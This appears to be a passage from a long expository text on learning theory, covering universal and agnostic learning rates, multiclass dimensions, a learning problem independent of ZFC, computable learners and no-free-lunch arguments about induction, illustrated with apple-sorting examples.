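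On an infinite VCL tree, the random path runs through nodes of growing size. Given a rate R(n), the proof uses widely separated sample sizes, each matched with a node on the path. The node matched with sample size n has total probability between R(n)/2 and R(n), divided evenly among its points. The node is large enough that each point has probability at most 1/n, and all later nodes together have probability at most 1/n. A sample of size n then misses a fixed share of the node's points, and the learner has to guess their labels. Along some path, the error exceeds R(n)/40 for infinitely many n. Since nodes of every size are available, R can be arbitrarily slow, which is why there are no rates between 1/n and arbitrarily slow.

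### Infinite VC dimension with exponential rates

Suppose that all rotten apples come from a single farm, and that farm k grows k kinds of apple. H contains every classifier that labels some of one farm's kinds rotten and everything else sound. This class shatters the k kinds of every farm k, so V is infinite and the fixed-sample theorem applies. Yet consider a learner that labels a kind rotten only if it has seen a rotten apple of that kind. Its error is the probability of the rotten kinds it has not seen. Only finitely many rotten kinds occur under any realizable distribution, so this error falls exponentially. The class has no infinite Littlestone tree, because once the root is labelled "rotten", only finitely many classifiers remain, all for the same farm. Adding the real cut-offs on a separate domain gives a class with infinite V and an optimal rate of 1/n.

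Natural classes also show the effect. Suppose the packer knows only that an apple at least as heavy and at least as soft as a rotten one is itself rotten, and that the machine reports weight and softness as whole numbers from zero up. Hanneke and Moran mention that the class of all such classifiers has infinite V but no infinite Littlestone tree. A simple learner labels an apple rotten if it is at least as heavy and as soft as some rotten apple in the sample. In any orchard, only finitely many rotten readings have no other rotten reading that is as low or lower on both scales, and the learner makes no errors once it has seen these. With real-valued measurements, the same class can label points on a falling line in any way, since none of them is both heavier and softer than another, and it then requires arbitrarily slow rates.

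Bousquet and colleagues give two more geometric examples of classes with exponential rates. The first is the class of half-spaces with positive coefficients on whole-number measurements, whereas half-spaces on real measurements have an optimal rate of 1/n. The second is the class of classifiers that label a case 1 if its features satisfy a fixed number of linear equations, for example when the cases labelled 1 lie on an unknown plane.

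### Arbitrarily slow without an infinite shattered set

The 1996 proof of the slow-rate theorem applies to any class that shatters every finite subset of some infinite set of points. Every such class has an infinite VCL tree, but some classes with an infinite VCL tree don't meet this condition.

To see this, let the domain be the points of an infinite VCL tree, all distinct. For each infinite path, H contains a classifier that gives the points on the path the labels that the path follows and labels every other point 0. The class has an infinite VCL tree by construction, but it shatters no two points from different nodes. If no path passes through both nodes, the two points cannot both have label 1. If one node lies below the other, label 1 at the lower point forces the path through its node, which fixes the label of the upper point. Every shattered set therefore lies within a single node,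 so it is finite. A proof of the lower bound for this class cannot rely on random labels on a fixed list of points and has to let the inputs vary with the labels.

### Universal and nonuniform learning compared

A class can be learnable at an exponential universal rate without being nonuniformly learnable. Suppose a single substance causes an allergy, and each case is a meal with a finite list of ingredients, labeled 1 if it contains the substance. The class H has one hypothesis for each possible substance, and there is one possible substance for every real number, so H is uncountable. Once a meal is labeled 1, only its finitely many ingredients could be the cause. H therefore has no infinite Littlestone tree, and its optimal rate is exponential.

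If H were a countable union of classes of finite VC dimension, one of them would contain infinitely many substances. But every infinite set of substances has infinite VC dimension. For any m, we can choose 2^m substances from the set, assign each a different string of m labels, and form m meals by putting a substance in the j-th meal if its j-th label is 1. The chosen substances shatter these meals. So H is not such a union, and by the theorem of Benedek and Itai it is not nonuniformly learnable.

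By contrast, the class H of finite sets of positive integers is nonuniformly learnable but requires arbitrarily slow universal rates, because it shatters every finite set of positive integers and so has an infinite VCL tree. The slow rates arise when the labels follow an infinite set. Such a distribution is still realizable for H, because finite sets achieve error arbitrarily close to zero, but nonuniform learning guarantees a sample size only for targets in H itself. Antos and Lugosi also require the target to belong to the class, and they give the finite sets of real numbers as an example with infinite V and an exponential rate. Their learner memorises the positive examples and soon has them all when the target is finite. The two results do not conflict, because they use different definitions of a realizable problem.

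### Four rates when labels are noisy

Other researchers soon extended the trichotomy to more labels and to active learning, but a general theory for noisy labels took until January 2026. Hanneke and Moran then showed that the same two trees determine the optimal rates in the agnostic setting, where the excess error is E L_n − L_H. There are four cases instead of three:

- If H is finite, with at least two classifiers, the rate is e^(−n).
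- If H is infinite but has no infinite Littlestone tree, the rate is e^(−o(n)), or nearly exponential. For every function ψ(n) that grows more slowly than n, such as n/ln n, some learner achieves e^(−ψ(n)), but no learner achieves e^(−n).
- If H has an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree, the rate is o(n^(−1/2)). The excess error times √n tends to zero for every distribution, but no specific rate faster than 1/√n holds for all of them.
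- If H has an infinite VCL tree, it requires arbitrarily slow rates.

Whole-number cut-offs show why noise prevents the exact exponential rate. In orchard 0, reading i has probability 2^(−i) for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and 90 per cent of apples are rotten whatever their reading. Orchard i is the same for readings below i, but all its apples with reading i or above are sound. A sample from orchard 0 contains about qn apples with reading i or above, where q = 2^(1−i). All of them are sound with probability roughly 0.1^(qn), and the sample then looks as if it came from orchard i. A learner that converges on orchard i will usually call reading i sound when it sees such a sample, which is wrong in orchard 0.

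The excess error in orchard 0 is therefore eventually at least a constant times 2^(−i) × 0.1^(qn). This holds for every i, and q shrinks as i grows, so the error falls more slowly than e^(−cn) for every c > 0. Hanneke and Moran extend the argument to every infinite class. Any such class has an eluder sequence, a sequence of labelled points in which, for each i, some classifier in the class agrees with the first i − 1 labels and disagrees with the i-th.

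The third rate is only slightly faster than the uniform rate of 1/√n. On a group of cases with total probability p, a learner with n examples cannot reliably detect a bias in the labels smaller than about 1/√(pn), and ignoring such a bias raises the error rate by about p/√(pn) = √(p/n). For the worst distribution at a given n, p can be close to 1. Under one fixed distribution, the biases still undetected at large n must belong to groups whose probability shrinks to zero. This makes the increase in error smaller than 1/√n, but p can shrink arbitrarily slowly. The proof places such groups along a random branch of a Littlestone tree.

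The learner used to prove the upper bounds must handle batches whose labels fit no classifier in H. In the nearly exponential case, it trains on every relabelling of each batch. One relabelling agrees with the best classifier, and the learner uses reserved data to find which of the resulting classifiers does well. A batch of 100 examples has about 10^30 relabellings, so this construction proves the rate but is impractical.

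It also works only if L_H equals the Bayes error. If L_H is higher, a universally consistent rule eventually does better than every classifier in H, so its excess error becomes negative. Hanneke and Moran therefore train both kinds of learner and choose between them on a third part of the data.

### What empirical risk minimisation achieves

ERM comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible rate for uniform learning but can do far worse for universal learning. In *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, Hanneke and Xu (2024) determined the rates that hold for every ERM learner in the realizable setting, including those that choose badly among the classifiers that fit the data. When ERM converges at all, the possible rates are e^(−n), 1/n, (log n)/n and arbitrarily slow.

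ERM does not guarantee an exponential rate even for whole-number cut-offs. Suppose every apple in the orchard is rotten and reading i has probability 2^(−i). ERM must return a cut-off and may place it just above the firmest apple in the sample. It then mislabels all firmer apples, whose total probability is of order 1/n. The packer's earlier rule avoids this by calling every apple rotten until a sound one appears, even though no cut-off in the class labels every apple rotten.

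The rate gains a logarithmic factor for the class of classifiers that each label exactly one kind of apple rotten. If no apple is rotten, ERM may again label a kind missing from the sample rotten, as in the example with 1,600 kinds. With m equally common kinds, some kind is typically missing until n reaches about m ln m, so the resulting error of 1/m is about (ln n)/n at that sample size. A fixed distribution can produce this rate at infinitely many sample sizes by combining groups of rarer and rarer kinds.

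Hanneke and Xu show that ERM has an exponential rate only for finite classes, and arbitrarily slow rates or worse whenever V is infinite. For infinite classes with finite V, the logarithm appears if H has an infinite star-eluder sequence. Roughly, this is a sequence of larger and larger sets of points on which classifiers that match the target on all earlier sets can differ from it at any single point. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* gives a simpler classification of rates for the agnostic setting: e^(−n) for finite classes, o(n^(−1/2)) for infinite classes with finite V, and arbitrarily slow or worse when V is infinite.

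| Class | V | Best rate, realizable | ERM, realizable | Best rate, agnostic | ERM, agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite, at least three classifiers | Finite | e^(−n) | e^(−n) | e^(−n) | e^(−n) |
| Whole-number cut-offs | 1 | e^(−n) | 1/n | e^(−o(n)) | o(n^(−1/2)) |
| Exactly one rotten kind | 1 | e^(−n) | (log n)/n | e^(−o(n)) | o(n^(−1/2)) |
| Real cut-offs | 1 | 1/n | 1/n | o(n^(−1/2)) | o(n^(−1/2)) |
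| Half-planes | 3 | 1/n | (log n)/n | o(n^(−1/2)) | o(n^(−1/2)) |
| Rot on one farm only | Infinite | e^(−n) | Arbitrarily slow or worse | e^(−o(n)) | Arbitrarily slow or worse |
| All classifiers on the positive integers | Infinite | Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow |

The entries for ERM give its rate when it makes the worst choice among the classifiers that fit the data. In the farm example, a learner that picks the fitting classifier with the fewest rotten kinds is also an ERM learner, and its rate is exponential, so the gap there comes from how ERM breaks ties. For whole-number cut-offs, a fixed tie-breaking rule does not help in the orchard where everything is rotten, because every cut-off in the class mislabels some apples.

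## More labels, other learning tasks and computable learners

A packer may want to know which of many fungi has infected an apple, not just whether it is rotten. The classifier must then choose from a set of labels that may be large or unlimited, as in language modelling, where new words keep appearing. Devroye's limit is more severe if H contains every such classifier. If each of K kinds of apple is assigned one of ten labels uniformly at random, a rule mislabels an unseen kind with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5. Smaller classes may still allow uniform learning, but the VC dimension applies only to two labels.

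### The Natarajan dimension

Balas Natarajan proposed an extension in the late 1980s. A class H shatters a set of points in Natarajan's sense if there are two labellings f and g that differ at every point of the set and, for every subset, H contains a classifier that agrees with f on the subset and with g on the remaining points. The Natarajan dimension N is the size of the largest set that H shatters in this sense. With two labels, N equals V.

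Devroye's proof works unchanged on these sets, because a coin toss at each point can choose between the labels of f and g. So if N is infinite, then for every n and every ε > 0, every rule has an expected error of at least 1/2 − ε under some realizable distribution.

If the number of labels is finite, a finite Natarajan dimension N is also enough for uniform learning. *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (Kalavasis, Velegkas and Karbasi, 2022) puts the worst expected error for k labels in the realizable setting between order N/n and order (N log k)/n, and ERM roughly achieves an error in this range.

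With unlimited labels, ERM can fail on a class that is easy to learn. Suppose a grower sprays the kinds of apple in a finite set A. Each sprayed apple has a label listing all of A, and every other apple is labeled "unsprayed". H contains one classifier for each finite set A. A learner can predict "unsprayed" for every apple until it sees a list, which reveals the target classifier. If a share p of the apples is sprayed, the learner's expected error after n training examples is p(1 − p)^n, which is below 1/n for every p.

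Suppose the grower sprays nothing and there are K equally common kinds. ERM may return the classifier for the set of all kinds missing from the sample. This classifier fits every example but mislabels every unseen kind, so its expected error is (1 − 1/K)^n, which is close to 1 when K is large. Uniform convergence fails for this class, although it is uniformly learnable. Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2025) note in *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* that Natarajan already knew of such classes.

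### Pseudo-cubes and the DS dimension

Natarajan asked whether a finite Natarajan dimension is still enough for learnability when the number of labels is unlimited. In *A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability* (2022), Brukhim, Carmon and colleagues proved that it is not, and that a class is learnable exactly when a dimension introduced by Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz in 2014 is finite.

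The labels of d points form a word of d letters. A pseudo-cube is a finite, non-empty set of words such that, for each word and each position, the set contains another word that differs only at that position. The DS dimension of H is the largest d for which the words that H produces on some d points include a pseudo-cube. With two labels, the only pseudo-cube is the set of all 2^d words, so the DS dimension equals V.

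More labels allow other pseudo-cubes. For two points, one example is

a1, a2, b2, b3, c3, c1.

For instance, the word a1 has the neighbours c1 and a2. But no two of the letters a, b and c combine with the same two digits, so the Natarajan dimension is only 1.

Devroye's argument also works on pseudo-cubes, although the labels are no longer independent. Draw a word at random from a pseudo-cube and let its letters be the labels of d equally common kinds. In the example, seeing the letter a rules out the digit 3, but 1 and 2 remain equally likely. Hanneke, Moran and Zhang (2023), in *Universal Rates for Multiclass Learning*, show that unseen labels remain similarly uncertain in every pseudo-cube. At most half of the words have a given letter at a given position, because each of these words has a neighbour with a different letter there, and no two of them share that neighbour. The words that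 agree with the labels seen so far also form a pseudo-cube on the remaining positions, because changing an unseen letter does not affect the seen ones. Any prediction for an unseen kind is therefore wrong with probability at least one half, so an infinite DS dimension rules out uniform learning.

Brukhim and colleagues separate the Natarajan dimension from the DS dimension by combining pseudo-cubes for every d, each with Natarajan dimension 1. Each pseudo-cube has its own points and labels, and its classifiers give one extra label to all other points. The combined class has Natarajan dimension 1 but infinite DS dimension, so it is not uniformly learnable.

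Such pseudo-cubes are hard to find. The smallest that Brukhim and colleagues know of have 6 words for two points, 54 for three and 118,098 for four. For the general case, they treat each word as a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, with its letters as corners. Neighbouring words share all corners but one, and a pair of points shattered in Natarajan's sense would form a loop of four edges. A topological construction that Tadeusz Januszkiewicz and Jacek Świątkowski published in 2003 gives finite complexes of every dimension without such loops. Finiteness is essential, because Brukhim and colleagues also describe an infinite class in which every classifier has a neighbour at every point, but which has DS dimension 1 and is learnable.

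### How many examples many labels require

If the DS dimension d is finite, the one-inclusion graph rule labels a new case correctly with probability at least 1/(d + 1) after d examples. This is usually too low for a majority vote to help. Brukhim and colleagues instead combine many such predictions into a menu, a short list of labels for each input that nearly always includes the right one. Choosing from the menu involves a limited number of labels, so a finite Natarajan dimension is enough for this final step.

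Their sample size grows like d^(3/2), whereas the lower bound grows like d. Pabbaraju (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning*, closed this gap by proving a conjecture that Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz had made in 2014. In the realizable setting,

9.64 × (d + log(2/δ))/ε

examples are enough for an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, however many labels there are. The learner is a majority vote of one-inclusion graph rules trained on longer and longer initial parts of the sample. The theorem also covers two labels. For half-planes, an error of 0.01 and 95 per cent confidence, it requires about 6,400 apples (with natural logarithms), compared with about 6 billion in the bound for three votes.

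In the agnostic setting both dimensions matter. Cohen and colleagues' bounds, combined with Pabbaraju's theorem, give a necessary and sufficient sample size of

d/ε + (N + log(1/δ))/ε²,

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost of finding a menu and the second the cost of choosing from it. For a pseudo-cube with d = 1,000 and N = 1, d/ε is 10,000 and N/ε² is 100 when ε = 0.1. When ε = 0.0001, they are 10 million and 100 million, so the Natarajan dimension determines the cost of very high accuracy.

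With noisy labels, the menu must include the label chosen by the best classifier in H in nearly all the cases where that classifier is right. Containing the right label often is not enough, as an example adapted from Cohen and colleagues shows. Suppose one fungus causes a third of all apple infections, 1,000 others share the rest equally, and an apple's appearance gives no clue to which fungus infected it. H contains the classifiers that always name the same fungus. A menu of the 1,000 rare fungi includes the right label two thirds of the time, twice as often as the best classifier in H is right. But any single choice from this menu is right less than once in a thousand cases.

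### Universal rates with many labels

For a fixed realizable distribution, the three binary rates carry over to more than two labels. Kalavasis and colleagues proved this for finitely many labels, using trees whose nodes are sets shattered in Natarajan's sense. For countably many labels, Hanneke, Moran and Zhang replaced these sets with pseudo-cubes to get a DSL tree, which takes the place of the VCL tree. A class therefore requires arbitrarily slow rates exactly when it has an infinite DSL tree. For classes with an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite DSL tree, they proved an upper bound of (log² n)/n, which Pabbaraju improved to the optimal 1/n. The lower bound for arbitrarily slow rates again uses random labels along a path down the tree.

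Hanneke and colleagues left open whether a measurable learner can be consistent for every realizable distribution when the label set is uncountable. The right dimension can change when an input has several correct labels. For countably many labels, *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) replaces a joint version of the DS dimension with a new "packed dimension".

### Learning without uniform convergence

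Vladimir Vapnik's general setting of learning covers more than classification. The learner chooses h from a set H to make the average of a loss f(h, Z) small, where Z is a random observation. According to *Multiclass learnability and the ERM principle* (2013), Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed in 2010 that problems in this setting can be learnable even if uniform convergence fails.

For example, suppose a machine has infinitely many dials, and a learner chooses settings h_1, h_2, … whose squares add up to at most 1. On each trial, a separate coin toss switches each dial on or off, and the loss is the sum of h_i² over the dials that are on. After n trials, infinitely many dials have never been on. Setting one of these to 1 and the rest to 0 gives no loss on the sample but an average loss of 1/2 on future trials. ERM may choose these settings however large n is. A learner that adds a small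 penalty on the sum of all h_i² sets every dial to 0, which is optimal.

In this example the best setting is obvious in advance. But the same kind of penalty also works when the best setting is unknown, if the loss is convex with a bounded slope, because the penalty keeps any single observation from changing the answer much. ERM fails on the coin tosses but some other learners succeed, so the example does not give a lower bound like Devroye's.

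### A task that the axioms of set theory do not settle

Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues (2017), in *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms*, study a task without labels called "estimating the maximum" (EMX). The learner sees n random points and must return a set from a given family whose probability is close to the highest in the family. The family contains all finite subsets of a domain, and every distribution puts all its mass on countably many points, so finite sets can have probability arbitrarily close to 1.

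If the points are whole numbers, the learner can return all numbers up to the largest in the sample. A new point exceeds all n sample points with probability at most 1/(n + 1). If the points are real numbers between 0 and 1, this rule fails because infinitely many numbers lie below the largest sample point. Returning only the sample points also fails, because they may have almost no probability mass.

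Ben-David and colleagues connect the task to a compression game. Alice receives a finite set S and sends Bob at most k of its points. Bob must answer with a finite set that contains all of S. If the points are whole numbers, k = 1 is enough, because Alice can send the largest and Bob can answer with every whole number up to it.

For real numbers, the answer depends on how many there are. The whole numbers have size ℵ_0, the next larger infinite size is ℵ_1, then ℵ_2, and so on. The continuum hypothesis states that the interval from 0 to 1 has size ℵ_1. If it does, Alice and Bob can agree on an order of the interval in which each point has only countably many predecessors, and on a numbered list of each point's predecessors. Alice sends the last point x of S in this order, together with the point of S that comes latest on x's list. Bob returns x and everything on the list up to and including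 that second point, so two points are enough. In general, k points are enough if and only if the domain is smaller than ℵ_k.

A strategy for the game gives a learner. The learner computes Bob's answer for every group of at most k sample points and returns a finite set that contains all these answers. Suppose Alice received the n sample points together with a new point. If she does not send the new point, the learner's set contains it. By symmetry, she sends it with probability at most k/(n + 1). Under the continuum hypothesis, k can be 2, so with 199 examples the expected probability outside the learner's set is at most 0.01 for every distribution.

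Conversely, a learner that succeeds on the uniform distribution over a large finite set recovers most of that set from a few of its points, which again gives a form of compression. The finite subsets of the interval are therefore learnable if and only if the interval's cardinality is less than ℵ_ω, the smallest cardinality greater than ℵ_n for every natural number n. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) neither prove nor refute that the interval is this small.

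No dimension like the VC dimension can therefore characterize learnability for all learning tasks. Finitely many points and classifiers are enough to show that a VC, Natarajan or DS dimension is at least d. The finite subsets of the whole numbers and the finite subsets of a domain of size ℵ_ω produce the same patterns on finitely many points, so any dimension of this kind would be the same for both families, yet only the first is learnable.

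Devroye's argument gives no lower bound for this task because it uses a finite set of points, and a learner that knows those points can return them all.

Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that the result has little direct bearing on practice. The axiom of choice guarantees that the order Alice and Bob need exists, but gives no way to compute it. The version published in 2019 is titled *Learnability can be undecidable*. Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, prefers "independent" and keeps "undecidable" for questions that no computer program can answer.

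### Learners that are computer programs

Agarwal and colleagues asked in 2020 what changes if the learner must be a program that halts on every sample and returns another program as its classifier. Classes with infinite V remain unlearnable, because Devroye's argument covers every function of the sample, computable or not. But for binary classifiers on the whole numbers, a finite V no longer guarantees learnability. Delle Rose, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2023), in *Find a witness or shatter*, credit Sterkenburg with the first example, a class with V = 1 and no computable learner.

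Delle Rose and colleagues also proved that H has a computable learner if and only if its effective VC dimension is finite. If V is at most k, any k + 1 points have a labelling that no classifier in H produces. The effective VC dimension is the smallest k for which a program can find such a labelling for any k + 1 points.

Sterkenburg had already proved that the condition is necessary, in *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (2022), by searching for the bad labelling that a no-free-lunch theorem guarantees. Suppose a program learns H and, given m examples, has error within 1/8 of the best in H with probability above 6/7. For any 2m points, by the textbook version of the fixed-sample theorem, there is a labelling on which the program has error at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. There are only 2^(2m) labellings, with (2m)^m possible samples for each, so a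 second program can try them all and find such a labelling. No classifier in H produces it, because the learner would then have succeeded on it.

In the realizable setting, the one-inclusion graph rule shows why the condition is also sufficient. The learner lists all labellings of the sample points and the new case that avoid the patterns the program has ruled out. This list is finite and includes the true labelling, and no k + 1 points take every possible labelling in it. The rule is therefore computable and has an expected error of at most k/(n + 1). The theorem of Delle Rose and colleagues also covers noisy labels.

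A diagonal argument produces a class H with V at most 1 and infinite effective VC dimension. List all pairs of a program and a number k, and give each pair its own block of k + 1 whole numbers. Run the program on its block. If it halts and returns a labelling, add to H the classifier that has this labelling on the block and 0 everywhere else. Every program that is supposed to find labellings H cannot produce therefore returns one that H does produce. At most one classifier in H gives any particular number the label 1, so H cannot shatter two points.

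If the labels always came from a function in this class, a program could still learn the class. It would predict 0 until it saw a number labelled 1, and then run the program for that number's block to find the target. With noisy labels, a number labelled 1 may belong to a block whose program never halts, and the learner would never finish.

When learners must be computable, it also matters whether they have to return a member of H. In the ordinary theory of binary classification, this requirement doesn't change which classes are learnable, because ERM learns every learnable class and always returns a member of H. Agarwal and colleagues found a class of classifiers, each assigning label 1 to exactly two numbers, that a program can learn only by returning classifiers outside the class. Delle Rose and colleagues constructed another class that computable learners can learn while returning only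 its members, but no computable function bounds the number of examples they need. *On the Computability of Multiclass PAC Learning* (2025) extends the theory to any finite number of labels, using computable versions of the Natarajan dimension.

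## What the theorem means for induction

Every guarantee so far rests on an assumption about the distribution, the hypothesis class or the way the examples arise. Philosophers have long asked what could justify such an assumption. In the eighteenth century David Hume argued that no reasoning can show that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones. Writers on machine learning often cite no-free-lunch theorems in support of Hume, but two different results share that name and support different conclusions.

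### One average, two theorems

Suppose there are five kinds of apple, and all apples of a kind have the same label. The packer has seen kinds 1, 2 and 3, all of them rotten. Four labellings of kinds 4 and 5 remain possible. The table shows the share of these two kinds that each of three predictions gets wrong.

| True labels of kinds 4 and 5 | Predict both rotten | Predict both sound | Predict 4 rotten, 5 sound |
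|---|---|---|---|
| rotten, rotten | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| rotten, sound | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| sound, rotten | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| sound, sound | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each column contains one 0, two halves and one 1, and the remaining possible prediction has the same errors in another order. This count is the same whatever labels the first three kinds have. So if the packer has seen those three, every rule has an average error of 1/2 on the other two over all 32 labellings.

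David Wolpert's 1996 theorem generalizes this count. *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (Wolpert 2021) restates it for any finite sets of inputs and labels and for many ways of measuring error. If all labellings have equal weight and error is measured only on inputs outside the sample, every learner has the same distribution of errors.

The middle step of Devroye's proof uses the same average, because labelling the points by coin toss gives every labelling equal weight. The last step is that, for each rule, some labelling gives an error at least as large as the average. In the table, every column has an error of 1/2 or more in some row, though not always the same row. The weights help to show that a bad labelling exists, but they do not appear in the conclusion.

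Wolpert's theorem therefore depends on how the labellings are weighted, whereas Devroye's requires only that the bad labelling be possible. Suppose the packer thinks that the five kinds are probably all alike. He gives a quarter of the weight to each of the two labellings that treat all kinds the same, and spreads the remaining half evenly over all 32 labellings. Once he has seen that kinds 1 to 3 are rotten, the rules are no longer equal, because the average error is 0.1 for predicting that kinds 4 and 5 are both rotten, 0.9 for predicting that both are sound, and 0.5 for predicting one of each. But it is still possible that both are sound, and then predicting that both are rotten is wrong both times. To avoid Devroye's result, the packer has to exclude some labellings altogether, for example by allowing only firmness cut-offs.

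### The case for scepticism

Sceptics hold that, without assumptions, no learner is better justified than any other. Cullen Schaffer, who published a version of Wolpert's theorem in 1994, called it a conservation law because a learner's gains on some problems are offset by losses on others.

The theorem applies even to methods that seem like common sense, such as cross-validation. Its opposite, "anti-cross-validation", chooses the learner that does worst on held-out examples. Wolpert considers a choice between two learners, one that always predicts the more common label in the sample and one that always predicts the rarer. If all apples are alike, anti-cross-validation is always wrong about new kinds of apple. But its average error over all labellings is 1/2, so it must do better than a coin toss under some other weighting of the labellings. Cross-validation makes the opposite predictions,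 so it does worse than a coin toss under that weighting.

Hume argued first that logic alone cannot show that induction will succeed, because induction could fail without contradiction. Sterkenburg and Grünwald compare the no-free-lunch theorems to this part of his argument. He then argued that experience cannot show it either, because an argument from past success to future success is itself an induction.

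The second part also has a formal counterpart. The packer might defend a rule by saying that it worked in ten earlier orchards. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) answer this defence in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* by treating each orchard as a single data point. With five kinds of apple, each orchard has 32 possible labellings. Even if the packer knows the first ten orchards completely, each of the 32 labellings of the eleventh appears in equally many of the possible continuations of the series. The rule's past success is therefore evidence about the eleventh orchard only if the packer already assumes that orchards resemble one another.

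Natural selection does not avoid this problem. In a toy model by Ebtekar and colleagues, each creature computes a fixed function from birth and survives a day only if it answers that day's question correctly. If all functions are equally common at the start, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on a new question on the fourth day.

The main objection to Wolpert's argument concerns the equal weights, which make both labels equally likely for an unseen apple, whatever the packer has seen. Rao and colleagues argued in 1995 that learning is impossible in such a universe, so it is no surprise that all learners do equally well there.

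Wolpert replies that the theorem's equal weights are a tool for comparing learners, not a claim about the world. Saying that the real weights are unequal does not by itself give a reason to prefer any particular learner. Wolpert also averages over all possible weightings and finds that if one learner beats another under some of them, it must do correspondingly worse under the rest.

This second average, taken evenly over all weightings, does not remove the difficulty, because it gives each labelling the same average weight and so reduces to the first calculation. Sterkenburg and Grünwald make the related objection that treating all weightings equally is as questionable as treating all labellings equally. They add that the burden of justifying the weights falls on Wolpert, since the claim that all learners are equal depends on them. The meaning of the weights is also unclear. They could be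 somebody's degrees of belief, but then equal weights are only one choice among many. They could instead be physical chances, but nobody has described a process that generates learning problems with such chances.

A result like Devroye's supports the sceptic better because it needs no weights over possible situations. It shows that every learner does badly in some situation where another learner does well. This conclusion is weaker than saying that all learners are equal. For example, under every noise-free distribution, a rule that remembers the labels it has seen is better than one that reverses them, if both make the same guesses on unseen inputs. Wolpert's theorem does not reflect this difference because it counts only errors on inputs outside the sample.

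### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that every fixed procedure from data to classifiers is biased, in that it does well in some situations and badly in others. They deny that this leaves standard learners unjustified. Empirical risk minimisation, for example, needs a hypothesis class as well as data. The user chooses this class for each problem, and it makes sense to ask how well the method does given that choice.

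Suppose the class contains 1,000 classifiers and the packer has 10,000 examples. Under every distribution, the expected error of empirical risk minimisation exceeds that of the best classifier in the class by at most √(ln 1000/20,000), or about 0.019. The opposite method, which picks the classifier with the most mistakes on the sample, has an expected error within the same margin of the worst classifier's. If the best classifier has an error of 0.05 and the worst 0.60, empirical risk minimisation has an expected error of at most 0.07 and the opposite method at least 0.58. A user with reason to trust the class therefore has reason to prefer empirical risk minimisation.

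This is compatible with Wolpert's theorem. If coin tosses label ten billion kinds of apple, each of the 1,000 classifiers will almost certainly mislabel very nearly half of them. The best and worst error rates then typically differ by less than 0.0001, so it hardly matters which classifier a method chooses. The two methods are equal on average because, for nearly all labellings, no classifier in the class does much better than guessing.

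The position draws on a local view of induction. Elliott Sober argued in 1988 that Hume made a logical error. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it does not follow that there is one assumption that every inference needs, such as the uniformity of nature. The same change in the order of "for every" and "there is" separates universal from uniform consistency. On the local view, the packer has to show only that firmness is a good guide to rot in apples, not that nature is uniform.

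The choice of class also needs to be justified. The packer may trust firmness cut-offs because rot softened fruit in the past, but that is another inductive inference with its own assumptions. Samir Okasha has argued that a chain of such local assumptions is less troubling than one large assumption about the whole world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this does not settle the matter, because the chain soon leads to beliefs that nobody obtained by machine learning. Justifying those beliefs is Hume's original problem, which the no-free-lunch theorems have not made worse.

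A second objection is that empirical risk minimisation has a bias of its own, whatever the hypothesis class, because it relies on the sample not being misleading. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree, but trace this reliance to the assumption that examples are drawn independently from one distribution. Given that assumption, they can prove that the reliance is justified.

Their defence works best when method and model are clearly separate. They concede that this separation is disputable for deep neural networks, and they suggest that nearest-neighbour rules may be better understood as procedures that work from the data alone. For k nearest neighbours, the guarantee without further assumptions is Stone's theorem, which concerns only the limit of infinite data.

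### A bias towards short descriptions

A more ambitious reply is that one bias suits every problem worth learning. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) argue for a bias towards labellings that a short computer program can produce. The length of the shortest program that outputs a string is its Kolmogorov complexity. This is very small for a string of a million ones, but typically about a million bits for the record of a million coin tosses. Ray Solomonoff introduced a related weighting in 1964, which gives each string the probability that a universal computer outputs it when fed random bits. Strings with short descriptions get large weights, as in structural risk minimisation over programs.

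Under this weighting, learners no longer all have the same average error. Lattimore and Hutter let a learner see all but a fixed number of the labels and prove that, if there are enough inputs, some learner has an average error below one half on the rest. When all the labels it has seen are 1, this learner predicts 1 for the rest. This works because the labelling that is 1 everywhere keeps a substantial weight however many inputs there are, while the weight of each labelling that differs from it only by a few 0s among the unseen inputs tends to zero as the number of inputs grows. Lattimore and Hutter call the result extremely weak because it gives no useful bound on how far below one half the error is.

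Their second theorem gives such a bound. The learner chooses the simplest labelling that fits all the examples. If it sees a small random share of the inputs, and the list of inputs is itself simple, the share of the remaining inputs that it mislabels is at most about

2 × (complexity of the true labelling in bits) / (number of labels seen).

For a labelling with a complexity of 1,000 bits and 100,000 labels seen out of ten million, the approximation gives 0.02. It omits constants that Lattimore and Hutter estimate at a few hundred bits, which could add about 0.01.

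The examples must cover the inputs broadly. Suppose each four-digit binary string is labelled with its first digit. A learner that sees only the first eight strings in numerical order, all labelled 0, will probably conclude that every label is 0 and be wrong about the other eight. With examples chosen at random, it would probably find the right pattern.

Most of Devroye's bad labellings lack structure, because coin tosses rarely produce a compressible string. But for every learner that a computer can run, there is also a bad labelling with a short description, namely the first labelling in numerical order on which that learner has the error that Devroye's theorem guarantees. A program could find this labelling by exhaustive search, as in Sterkenburg's proof about computable learners, although the search would take impractically long. With ten billion kinds, 100 million examples and a learner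 whose program is 10,000 bits long, the labelling is ten billion bits long but has a description of little more than 10,000 bits. The learner's expected error on it is at least 0.495, whereas Lattimore and Hutter's bound for their own learner is below 0.001.

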